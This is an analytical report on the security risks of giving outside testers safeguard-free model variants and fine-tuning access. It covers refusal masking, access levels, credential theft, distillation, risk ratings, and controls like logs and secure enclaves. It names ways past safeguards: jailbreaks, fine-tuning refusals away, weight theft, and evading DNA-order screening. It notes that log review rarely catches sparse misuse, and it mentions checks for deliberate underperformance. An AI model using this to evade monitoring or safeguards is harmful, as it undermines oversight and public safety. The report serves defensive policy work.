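# Security risks of giving outside testers safeguard-free AI models and fine-tuning access

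## What outside testers receive and why the safeguards come off

Companies that build advanced AI models let some people and organisations they do not employ examine those models, often shortly before release. These outside testers check what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. Some are non-profits, such as SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks. Others are security firms, such as Irregular, or government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

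Safeguards make it hard to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses every question about viruses, the tester learns nothing about its virology knowledge. Testers therefore ask for a version that answers everything, and some also ask for permission to train the model further. Developers limit access to this version because it would be just as useful to a criminal.

### Refusals, filters and weights

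Developers protect a model in two main ways. The first is refusal training, in which a model that has already learned from large amounts of text is trained further to turn down harmful requests. This changes the model itself. The second is a filter, or classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, and most large developers now use both. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters so that the two are less likely to fail together.

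A developer can switch off a filter without changing the model. Refusal training can't be switched off this way, so the developer needs a different version of the model. OpenAI calls this a "helpful-only" model in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a public account of its work with outside testers, and says it produces one through further training. Bowen and colleagues point out that an earlier copy without refusals may never have existed, because developers often train for several goals at once. If none exists, someone has to build the helpful-only version.

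A safeguard-free variant is a version of a model that answers harmful requests because refusal training, filters or both are absent. "Unmitigated" and "pre-mitigation" mean much the same. These labels are used loosely, and a variant with its filters off may still refuse many requests. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" for cybersecurity still refused requests. Developers can also lift safeguards for only some subjects. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted.

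The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer, who cannot take the copy back. Developers of open-weight models intend this, and let anyone download, modify and run them. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell remote access. Users send requests to the developer's servers, which return the answers, and the developer can record these exchanges or cut off access. A tester can use a safeguard-free variant in this way without holding the weights. But the tester keeps the answers, and with enough of them could train another model to copy the first one's abilities, a technique known as distillation.

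A fine-tuning interface lets testers change the model as well as query it. The tester submits training data, such as several thousand questions with sample answers, and the developer's servers train a copy of the model on it. The tester can then query that copy, but its weights stay on the servers. This lets a tester train away refusals, or train the model in a narrow field to see how much it improves. An attacker who had stolen the weights could do both, so testing with fine-tuning gives a more realistic estimate of the worst case than queries alone.

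### How a refusal hides an ability

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot not to discuss chess. A tester gives it 100 chess problems. It solves 40 and says it cannot help with the other 60. Its score of 40% makes it look like a weak player, but the version without refusal training solves 95 of the same problems.

The same thing happens with real models. On four biology tests of Astra, OpenAI published both the raw score and a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. It compared both scores with thresholds it had derived from human experts' performance.

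| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols, open questions | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The tacit-knowledge test is the only one where refusals decide whether Astra scores above or below the threshold. It has 60 questions, so the percentages work out to 38 correct, 16 refused or only partly answered, and 6 wrong. SecureBio's correction leaves refused questions out of the count, which would make the score 38 out of 44, or about 86%. Astra therefore has three possible scores, each based on a guess about how it would have answered the 16 questions. Counting them all as correct assumes that Astra knew every answer, while leaving them out assumes that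 it knows dangerous material about as well as it knows the rest. Testers who have a version that answers all 60 questions don't need to guess.

Removing refusals does not always raise a model's score. OpenAI also ran helpful-only models on harder biological design tasks. On one, which asks how small changes to a human protein affect its function, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and ordinary Astra scored 0.40. On another, about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only model scored 0.45 and ordinary Astra 0.42. Refusals were evidently masking little ability on these tasks. The small differences also show that a helpful-only model is a separate product whose skills can differ slightly from those of the model on sale. The difference need not be large. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models into roughly helpful-only ones, refusals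 fell sharply and accuracy on a chemistry test held up.

Developers also don't assume that a helpful-only version answers as well as it can. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes a description of a check in which Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, and had another model look for refusals and deliberate mistakes.

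Bowen and colleagues argue that attackers can get around a model's refusals by finding a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying), misusing a commercial fine-tuning service, or stealing the weights. These attacks matter little if the model is harmless even without safeguards, but a developer whose model has dangerous abilities depends on the safeguards and on its own security, and should plan accordingly. Somebody has to test the model both with and without safeguards to find out which situation the developer is in. In July 2026, Anthropic tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 for online influence campaigns. It found that the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign by itself, and that the finished model refused to try.

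Researchers who can't get unprotected models have to measure their abilities indirectly. Bowen and colleagues could not get unprotected versions of four commercial models, so they estimated the models' chemistry knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused. They then turned the questions into open requests, kept the 39 that a filter flagged as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied. They call the multiple-choice score a lower bound on ability and say that testing an unprotected version would have been ideal.

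### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Specialists sort access by how far a tester can see into a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use three levels:

- **Black-box access:** the tester sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access:** the tester also gets a partial view of the workings, such as the probability that the model gave to each word, or may fine-tune the model on data of the tester's choosing.
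- **White-box access:** the tester can read and change the model's internal states and can fine-tune it with a training objective of the tester's own design.

A developer can give even white-box access without handing over a copy of the model, either by providing an interface on its own servers or by inviting the tester to its premises.

These levels describe how much of the system a tester can see, not which requests the model will answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore list helpful-only models and disabled filters under black-box access, since the tester still only sends queries and reads replies. In the tests of Astra, four private firms that specialise in attacking safeguards had grey-box access to a protected version, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. SecureBio had a helpful-only version, which counts as black-box access so long as it only sent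 queries. SecureBio's version ranks lower on the scale, but it is more useful to somebody who wants a harmful answer.

Charnock and colleagues write that black-box access maintains "strong security guarantees", which is reasonable for the model's weights and design. But they also warn that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. An agreement that promises "black-box access" therefore leaves the risk of misuse unsettled unless it also specifies which version of the model the tester will get.

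### What testers get today

OpenAI, which has published the fullest account, reported in November 2025 that organisations testing GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks had used versions with and without safeguards. It also gave a panel of subject experts helpful-only models for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The experts tried out their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. By default, OpenAI offers testers the model it intends to release, and it gives deeper access only when a test requires it. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish.

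OpenAI's list of access types in that account does not include fine-tuning rights. To find out how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results. It chose this arrangement because few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and skill for such experiments.

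OpenAI made similar arrangements for Astra in September 2026. SecureBio received an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two protected configurations, and OpenAI turned its filters off for the ability tests. SecureBio used the helpful-only version for some of the most sensitive work, including a test of how well the model could help someone evade DNA-order screening. Its virology knowledge scores came from the ordinary version and exclude questions the model refused. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges against real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, but OpenAI does not state which version Irregular used. If that version could still refuse requests, Astra may be able to solve more than 86. AISI examined how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning but ran out of time before testing Astra on longer tasks with tools.

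Anthropic regularly builds helpful-only versions for its own tests, but less is documented about what it gives outsiders. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and data about its filters. A year later it kept its newest model, on sale as Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing. Selected American organisations can still use the Mythos version through trusted-access programmes. Charnock and colleagues note that testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week.

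The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is older and comes from a March 2025 review by Bowen and colleagues. Google had published dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place. Meta had summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a single sentence, so readers could not tell whether the safeguards were on. Both findings are about what the companies published on models now several generations old, and either company may since have changed what it gives testers.

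According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent testers sufficient access, including to unmitigated model versions where appropriate. The Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues observe, so developers and testers have to negotiate it.

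Developers who want to limit this access argue that each additional person or organisation that can use a restricted model makes a leak, theft or misuse more likely. Advocates of wider testing answer that small teams can do the work safely if the developer first vets the people and their organisation's security, then gives them only remote access and logs what they do. Others want the testing to take place inside the developer, or want the state to do it.

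## The developers' case for keeping this access scarce

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build the most advanced AI models, sets out developers' shared position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside testing but says testers should get "only the minimum information necessary" and offer "sufficient security guarantees", particularly if the developer chooses to share a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Testers must also show that they can handle such access responsibly before they receive it.

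These conditions leave most of the decision to the developer. The Frontier Model Forum expects strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls, but it sets no standard that would entitle testers to access if they met it. It thinks a representative version of the model may be enough for testers who design their own tests, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

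The argument for scarcity is that a criminal who gains access to a safeguard-free model doesn't have to get past the usual refusals and filters. If the public model is well protected, the easiest way to get its dangerous knowledge may be through a small organisation that has a login to the safeguard-free version. The developer can cut off that login within minutes of noticing a problem, but it can't take back answers that someone has already read.

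Developers also have less control over a tester's staff and computers than over their own. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that protective measures take staff time and that developers may have nobody with the right experience to spare. Developers can also run many of the tests themselves. Later testers will probably find less that is new than the first one did, but they need the same kind of access.

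Security here covers both commercial risks to the developer and risks to public safety. According to Hurel and colleagues, AI companies are chiefly concerned about leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model, and some of these concerns are commercial. Plain queries to a safeguard-free variant reveal little about how the developer built the model, but they can give the wrong person dangerous help. A developer could therefore have good reason to restrict them even if it isn't worried about its trade secrets.

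### Misuse, stolen logins and forgotten accounts

The simplest way to cause harm requires no hacking. A member of a testing team, or someone who has bribed or threatened one, could ask the safeguard-free model for help with a real attack. They wouldn't obtain the model itself, but they could keep getting answers until the developer cuts off their access.

Charnock and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, and it probably is. But it would be hard to spot, because testers are supposed to ask for dangerous material. SecureBio, for example, tested how well Astra could help someone evade DNA-order screening. A developer who saw such a request in a log couldn't tell from the words alone whether the tester was evaluating the model or planning to use the reply.

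An outsider with the tester's login details can get the same answers. They might obtain those details by tricking an employee into revealing a password, breaking into the tester's systems or paying an insider. The thief then has whatever access the tester had, until somebody notices.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals stole AI keys, the codes that let a program use a model, from several victims. The company links the thieves to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. They used one key to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, for about three weeks, which is longer than some testers get for a whole evaluation. The operations ran on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, all ordinary commercial models. A key to a safeguard-free version would have been more useful to the thieves because the model would have refused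 less.

A stolen login can also give attackers control of more than the account it belongs to. In another case Anthropic describes, attackers went from a single stolen developer token (another kind of digital key) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If a tester kept transcripts from a safeguard-free variant in the cloud, attackers could steal those too.

Access can also continue after the contract ends. A former employee may still have a working password, or an attacker may find a forgotten account. Either would get the tester's old access, with less chance that anyone is watching. Hurel and colleagues worry that long-lasting access lets somebody extract information gradually.

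Their example is weak, however. An Anthropic contractor left a folder of training guidance open on the internet, but the folder didn't give anyone access to a model, and there was no evidence of malicious use. The worry is reasonable because forgotten accounts are a familiar problem in computer security, but this case provides little evidence of how often testers' accounts stay open.

### Copying a model from its answers

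Testing also leaves a record of questions and answers, which somebody could use for distillation. The attacker needs a large number of answers, a model of their own to train and enough computing power to train it. The resulting model has some of the original's abilities, and the original developer can't switch it off. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

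In that February post, the company accused three Chinese developers of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it made further accusations, with much larger numbers. The Alibaba figures below come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and the later Moonshot figures come from The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

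| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

Anthropic counted the exchanges and attributed them itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

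A tester needs far fewer exchanges for a test made up of questions. Bowen and colleagues used about 400 questions in their chemistry test, and OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60. Asking 1,000 questions ten times each would take 10,000 exchanges, which is a fifteenth of the number in the smallest campaign in the table and less than a ten-thousandth of the number in the largest.

Tests in which the model uses tools need many more exchanges, because the model may act and read the result hundreds of times in one task. If a tester gave the model ten attempts at each of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges, and each attempt took 100 steps, the total would be 226,000 exchanges, counting each step as one. That is more than in the DeepSeek campaign.

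A limit on volume would still stop a tester from copying a model on the scale that Anthropic alleges against Alibaba. It should also be easier to enforce on testers than on the public, because a tester has a few accounts and the developer knows whose they are. The fraudulent accounts in the February campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, and when Anthropic banned one, another took its place.

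But a limit loose enough for testing would leave room for smaller thefts. Anthropic says that some distillers want only tens of thousands of unique tasks, which they can use to train their own model by trial and error. A tester could collect that many within a normal allowance. A much tighter limit would spoil the tests, since Charnock and colleagues warn that usage caps may prevent statistically significant results. A limit is also less useful against someone who wants instructions for one attack, because a few answers may be enough.

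The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that the most valuable data for distillers are transcripts of the reasoning Claude writes out before it responds. The company's newest defences focus on these transcripts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives an early estimate that these defences have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, that estimate concerns extracted reasoning, so it doesn't apply to every kind of answer.

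Some testers are allowed to see and keep a model's written reasoning because it helps them tell a refusal from a real lack of ability. This is the kind of material that Anthropic is trying hardest to keep from distillers, and a developer that shares it has to rely on the tester to store it safely.

So far, though, Anthropic's evidence is mainly about fake customers. The distillers it described in February bought access from resellers who ran thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic lists security research programmes, education accounts and start-up accounts among the routes people most often exploit to set up such accounts. This suggests that some attackers pose as researchers, which is a reason to check who applies, but it doesn't show that an established tester has ever passed its records to a distiller.

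Distillers can also extract a lot from public products. The Tribune reports that Anthropic claims the Chinese developer Zhipu extracted hacking abilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks to date. A distiller who can do that through ordinary accounts has little need for a tester's login, except for subjects that the public models refuse to help with.

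### Leaked knowledge and stolen weights

A tester who attacks a model's safeguards learns which attacks work. If the tester's notes leak, anyone with a customer account can try the same methods on the public model. Charnock and colleagues list ways around safeguards and weaknesses in filters as information that could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum likewise urges care with documents that describe safeguards in detail.

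This danger comes mostly from tests of protected models, such as the four private firms' attacks on Astra's safeguards, so refusing to share a safeguard-free version would do little to prevent it. The developer may also be able to fix a weakness once it learns that the method has leaked.

Some testers work for several developers, and Charnock and colleagues point out that they may also accidentally carry knowledge from one company into their work for another. This is mainly a commercial concern.

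Theft of the weights would be the worst outcome, because the developer could never switch off the thief's working copy. But stealing them requires access to the files or the servers that hold them, and a login that only allows queries doesn't give access to either.

Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others on how to query a model and infer details of its design, such as its size, from the probabilities it returns for each word. Developers can prevent most of this by withholding those probabilities, and knowing a model's size is not nearly enough to copy the model.

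If someone steals a model's weights, it matters little whether the model has safeguards, since the thief can train its refusals away. The risk of theft is a good reason for a developer to keep the weights on its own servers, but a much weaker reason to stop a tester from querying the model there.

### How RUSI rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate these risks systematically for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They list seven categories of risk, plus "weaponisation", by which they mean using a model's abilities to cause real harm, and rate each for different kinds of access. A "high" rating means the access is a main cause of the danger and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly but isn't the main cause, and "low" means it contributes little.

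These are their ratings for querying a model, for reading its internal workings and for changing them, which includes fine-tuning:

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
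| Getting around safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlives the agreement | Medium | Not applicable | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model carries the most risk, and that querying is among the least risky kinds of access overall. They also warn against treating any access as harmless, because an attacker can use a minor foothold to reach something more valuable. They suggest controls for most of these risks.

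The ratings are expert opinion. The team held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, some of them from leading AI developers and testing organisations. Google supported the project, though the authors say the paper's views aren't necessarily Google's. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The table is a useful guide to what informed people worry about, but it doesn't show how often any of these threats occurs.

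Hurel and colleagues also rate how deeply a tester can access a model without separately rating whether it still refuses dangerous requests, which is the question that matters most for safeguard-free variants. They treat the removal of safety controls as something an attacker with permission to change the model might do. In a helpful-only variant, the developer has already removed those controls before the tester logs in.

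As a result, querying a safeguard-free variant gets the same ratings as querying a public chatbot, including "medium" for weaponisation. By the authors' definition, the weaponisation rating should probably be "high", because the variant gives dangerous answers on request and an attacker would find them much harder to get without it. The "high" rating for getting around safeguards doesn't make up for this, because that row covers the effort needed to defeat protections, and the variant may have none.

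A developer who relied on the table might guard fine-tuning and the weights closely but treat plain queries as routine, even queries to its most dangerous variant. RUSI's ratings understate the developers' objection on this point.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Part of the objection is that each additional holder of a safeguard-free variant raises the chance of a compromise. If, for illustration, each holder has a 1% chance of a compromise in any year, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* holders suffers a compromise during the year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4.9% for five holders and 39.5% for 50.

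The 1% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If better security reduced each holder's risk to 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise among 50 holders would be 4.9%, about the same as for five holders at 1%. A developer can therefore lower the total risk by choosing more careful holders as well as by choosing fewer of them.

The calculation also assumes that everyone keeps their access all year. Charnock and colleagues note that two testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for less than a week. If the risk builds up evenly over time, 50 testers with one week each would have a combined risk of about 1%. That figure holds only if their logins stop working when the week ends. An account left open brings the risk back up towards the yearly figure.

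Employees, contractors and selected customers may have the same access as testers. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, adding five testers raises the chance of at least one compromise from zero to 4.9% when there are no other holders, and from 36.4% to 39.5% when there are already 45. A company that supplies a version with fewer safeguards to many trusted customers therefore gains less security from turning testers away than a company that keeps such a version to itself.

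Holders of this access share risks because many organisations use the same software and cloud services. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In a separate case, an attacker reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single supplier. The stolen AI keys mentioned earlier also came from the victims' software suppliers, so a tester could protect its own systems well and still have its login stolen.

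The effect of a shared supplier depends on where the risk comes from. If each holder's entire 1% risk came from one supplier that all 50 used, the chance of any compromise would be only 1%, but an attacker could get all 50 logins at once. If the supplier instead added a shared 1% risk on top of each holder's own 1%, the chance would rise from 39.5% to 40.1% for 50 holders and from 4.9% to 5.9% for five. The proportional increase is larger for the small group, so keeping the list short gives less protection than the simple formula suggests.

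There are few capable testers, and some work for several developers, so a break-in at one testing organisation could expose restricted models from more than one company. If every developer limits access to the same few trusted testers, each developer has fewer outside organisations to worry about, but an attacker has more to gain from breaking into any one of them.

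## The advocates' case for small vetted teams, remote interfaces and logs

Supporters of wider testing accept that thieves steal logins and that a tester could misuse a model, but argue that these are ordinary security problems with known remedies, such as vetting, remote connections and logs.

Controlled remote use of this kind is called structured access. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager set out the kinds of access outside researchers might need, from plain queries to fine-tuning. In 2024 Stephen Casper and others argued that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues build on both papers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell matched the threats to remote testing with technical defences. Hurel and colleagues cite a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and others, who found no consensus on the minimum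 access an outside test requires.

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with more access miss fewer dangerous abilities, which helps the developer decide whether to release the model. They acknowledge that this access creates risks, but say developers can "likely" reduce them with controlled interfaces, contracts and physical security, which other industries already use. They conclude that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" for the leading developers and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Their version of it includes helpful-only models, the option to switch filters off and fine-tuning on the tester's own data.

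The advocates also read the EU's Code of Practice as requiring signatories to give outside testers the version of a model with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release, though they admit that the Code is open to interpretation. They argue that providing the same version before release should carry much the same risk, so a developer that accepts giving access after release has little reason to refuse it beforehand.

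Charnock and colleagues also suggest, less convincingly, that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, since developers often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But developers choose which tests to allow and how much access to give, so their willingness to allow some tests is poor evidence that deeper access would be worth the risk.

The biggest gap concerns misuse by testers. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a tester who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, but they don't address it separately. They offer a general list of measures, such as encrypted file transfer, non-disclosure agreements and records of who connected and what they did. Many of these protect the developer's secrets, and it isn't obvious which would also stop someone from misusing the model's answers.

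### RUSI's list of controls

Hurel and colleagues offer a more detailed list, with controls for each of their risk categories. The main ones are:

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Secure enclaves; systems that block exports; watermarked answers | Logging and review of sessions; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
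| Learning enough to build a similar model | Access limited to the agreed task | Review of query patterns | Ban on collecting answers for distillation |
| Getting around safeguards | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits; coordinated disclosure of weaknesses | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting; coordinated disclosure of dangerous abilities | Prompt reporting of dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
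| Accidental exposure | Enclaves; secure places to handle data | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Stolen login details | Hardware keys; the fewest permissions that will do | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access; duty to report breaches |
| Access that outlives the agreement | Automatic expiry | Checks when staff leave or work ends | Fixed end date; search for dormant accounts |

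The developer and the tester share responsibility for the contract terms and most of the procedures. The developer alone is responsible for every technical control, so even a careful tester can't make the arrangement safe alone.

The table has the least on weaponisation, the risk that matters most with a safeguard-free variant. The only technical control it lists for that risk is giving different testers different levels of access. It lists session logging under model theft, but a developer would also need logs to discover that a tester had asked for help with a real attack.

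### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a non-profit with four biologists wants to find out whether a new model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. It asks for a helpful-only version for 20 working days, the period the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

The developer first confirms the four biologists' identities, checks their backgrounds and inspects the non-profit's computer security. This vetting should keep out impostors and organisations with poor security. It can't guarantee that a biologist who passes won't later take a bribe, and it doesn't prevent accidents. OpenAI has reported that its models reached the public internet during tests with reduced safeguards at two outside testing partners.

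A contract then defines the task, forbids collecting the model's answers for distillation and sets a deadline for reporting a breach. Tlaie and Farrell recommend clear penalties for disclosure and training in which staff rehearse their response to a breach, and they warn that confidentiality terms must not silence whistleblowers. A good contract makes careless behaviour less likely and gives the developer grounds to sue. But it does not bind someone who steals a login, and it is unlikely to deter anyone prepared to help with a biological attack.

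Each biologist then receives a hardware key, a small device that must be present at login. The key works only with the genuine site, so an attacker who tricks a biologist into typing a password on a fake page still can't get in. Tlaie and Farrell rate that kind of attack at the second of five levels of attacker capability, which means many criminals could attempt it. The key doesn't protect against an insider or malicious software on a laptop that is already logged in.

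Automated tests are another weak spot. Nobody can touch a device each time a script sends a question, so the script usually carries its own digital key. Criminals stole AI keys of this sort in the cases described earlier. Tlaie and Farrell rank accidentally posting such a key at the lowest level on both their scales, because it takes neither skill nor malice. The developer can limit the damage by making the key expire within hours and work only from the non-profit's network.

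The login leads to a scoped endpoint, an address on the developer's servers that accepts only the requests needed for the agreed task. The biologists can query one version of one model, up to a daily limit. They can't fine-tune it, download files or reach other models. These limits prevent access to the weights and make large-scale copying much harder.

A scoped endpoint can also limit misuse. The developer can switch off the biology filter and leave the cybersecurity filter running. A dishonest biologist would then find it harder to get help with a cyberattack, but could still get help with a biological attack because the test requires the biology filter to be off.

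The developer's servers log every query and answer. Logs may deter misuse, and they help investigators afterwards, but they can't prevent it. Reviewers can easily spot a sudden rise in volume or a login from an unexpected country, but a few bad requests are much harder to find. If the team asks 1,000 questions ten times each, a reviewer who spends a minute on each exchange needs about 167 hours, or roughly 20 working days. Reading a random 1% would take under two hours, but if five of the exchanges were malicious, the reviewer would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them.

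Reviewers are more likely to catch misuse in the logs if the biologists file a test plan in advance. Software can then flag exchanges that don't match the plan for a reviewer to read. A dishonest tester could still write the questions they want answered into the plan, and the reviewer would need to know enough biology to notice.

The accounts expire automatically after 20 working days. This keeps forgotten logins from staying active, as long as the digital keys used by scripts expire too. It doesn't affect answers that someone has already copied.

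Finally, the non-profit deletes its transcripts, so that anyone who breaks in later finds nothing. The developer can demand a signed statement but can't confirm that every copy is gone. Deletion also means that nobody can recheck the results if the developer disputes them. The developer could avoid the problem by keeping all the transcripts on its own system and blocking exports, but the biologists would then have to do all their analysis there, and someone could still photograph the screen.

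Together these steps protect well against outsiders and carelessness, but much less against a vetted biologist who asks for a few answers within the agreed subject and writes them down. The log is the control most likely to reveal this, but some testers have good reasons not to want the developer to keep one.

### When testers want to keep their questions private

A full log gives the developer a copy of the test questions. If the questions end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that this limits how far anyone can trust the results. The developer could also study the questions to learn what a tester looks for and prepare the model accordingly.

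Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that good outside testing has to protect both the developer's and the tester's secrets. They find that existing arrangements don't do this adequately and that testers' privacy in particular has received too little attention.

The simplest remedy is for the developer to keep no record. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company already doesn't retain eligible business customers' prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A tester on the same terms could keep its questions private, but OpenAI would have nothing to examine if it later suspected misuse. OpenAI says some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, but it currently checks these customers' interactions one at a time.

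OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends the company a narrowly defined warning signal. Anthropic instead requires business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention.

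Both policies are for customers. Automatic warnings would work less well for testers, who ask dangerous questions as part of their job and would constantly set off false alarms.

### Secure enclaves and how ready they are

A secure enclave is a technical way to protect both sides' secrets. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected part of a computer's processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the machine. The enclave can receive encrypted data, then decrypt and process it inside.

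The two sides also need to know what software the hardware is running, so the hardware uses a built-in key to sign a record of that software, and a separate service checks the record. This process is called attestation. If the record matches the software both sides agreed on, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The model can then answer the questions without either party seeing the other's material.

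In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The trial used harmless substitutes, with GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of both. After each organisation reviewed and approved the code, the enclave ran it, returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

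The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it used no real secrets, and the researcher could see the model's full design, which a commercial developer would want to hide.

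*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement by the non-profit OpenMined, describes a 2026 pilot with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The tests ran in enclaves on Google's cloud. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The announcement gives no scores, and OpenMined is describing its own software.

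This was an advance, since Tlaie and Farrell had written in 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Google hasn't published the size of Flash-Lite, but a commercial model of this kind very probably has billions. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, and the largest models run across many chips. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. Tlaie and Farrell think only an elite adversary could carry out such attacks.

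Enclaves also need careful engineering. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits discusses a system that runs AI on users' messages without letting Meta, WhatsApp's owner, read them. The firm says builders must check all critical data, trust nothing they haven't checked and test whether they can detect a misbehaving component. More practical work is under way, including a collaboration between OpenMined and NIST, the US standards institute.

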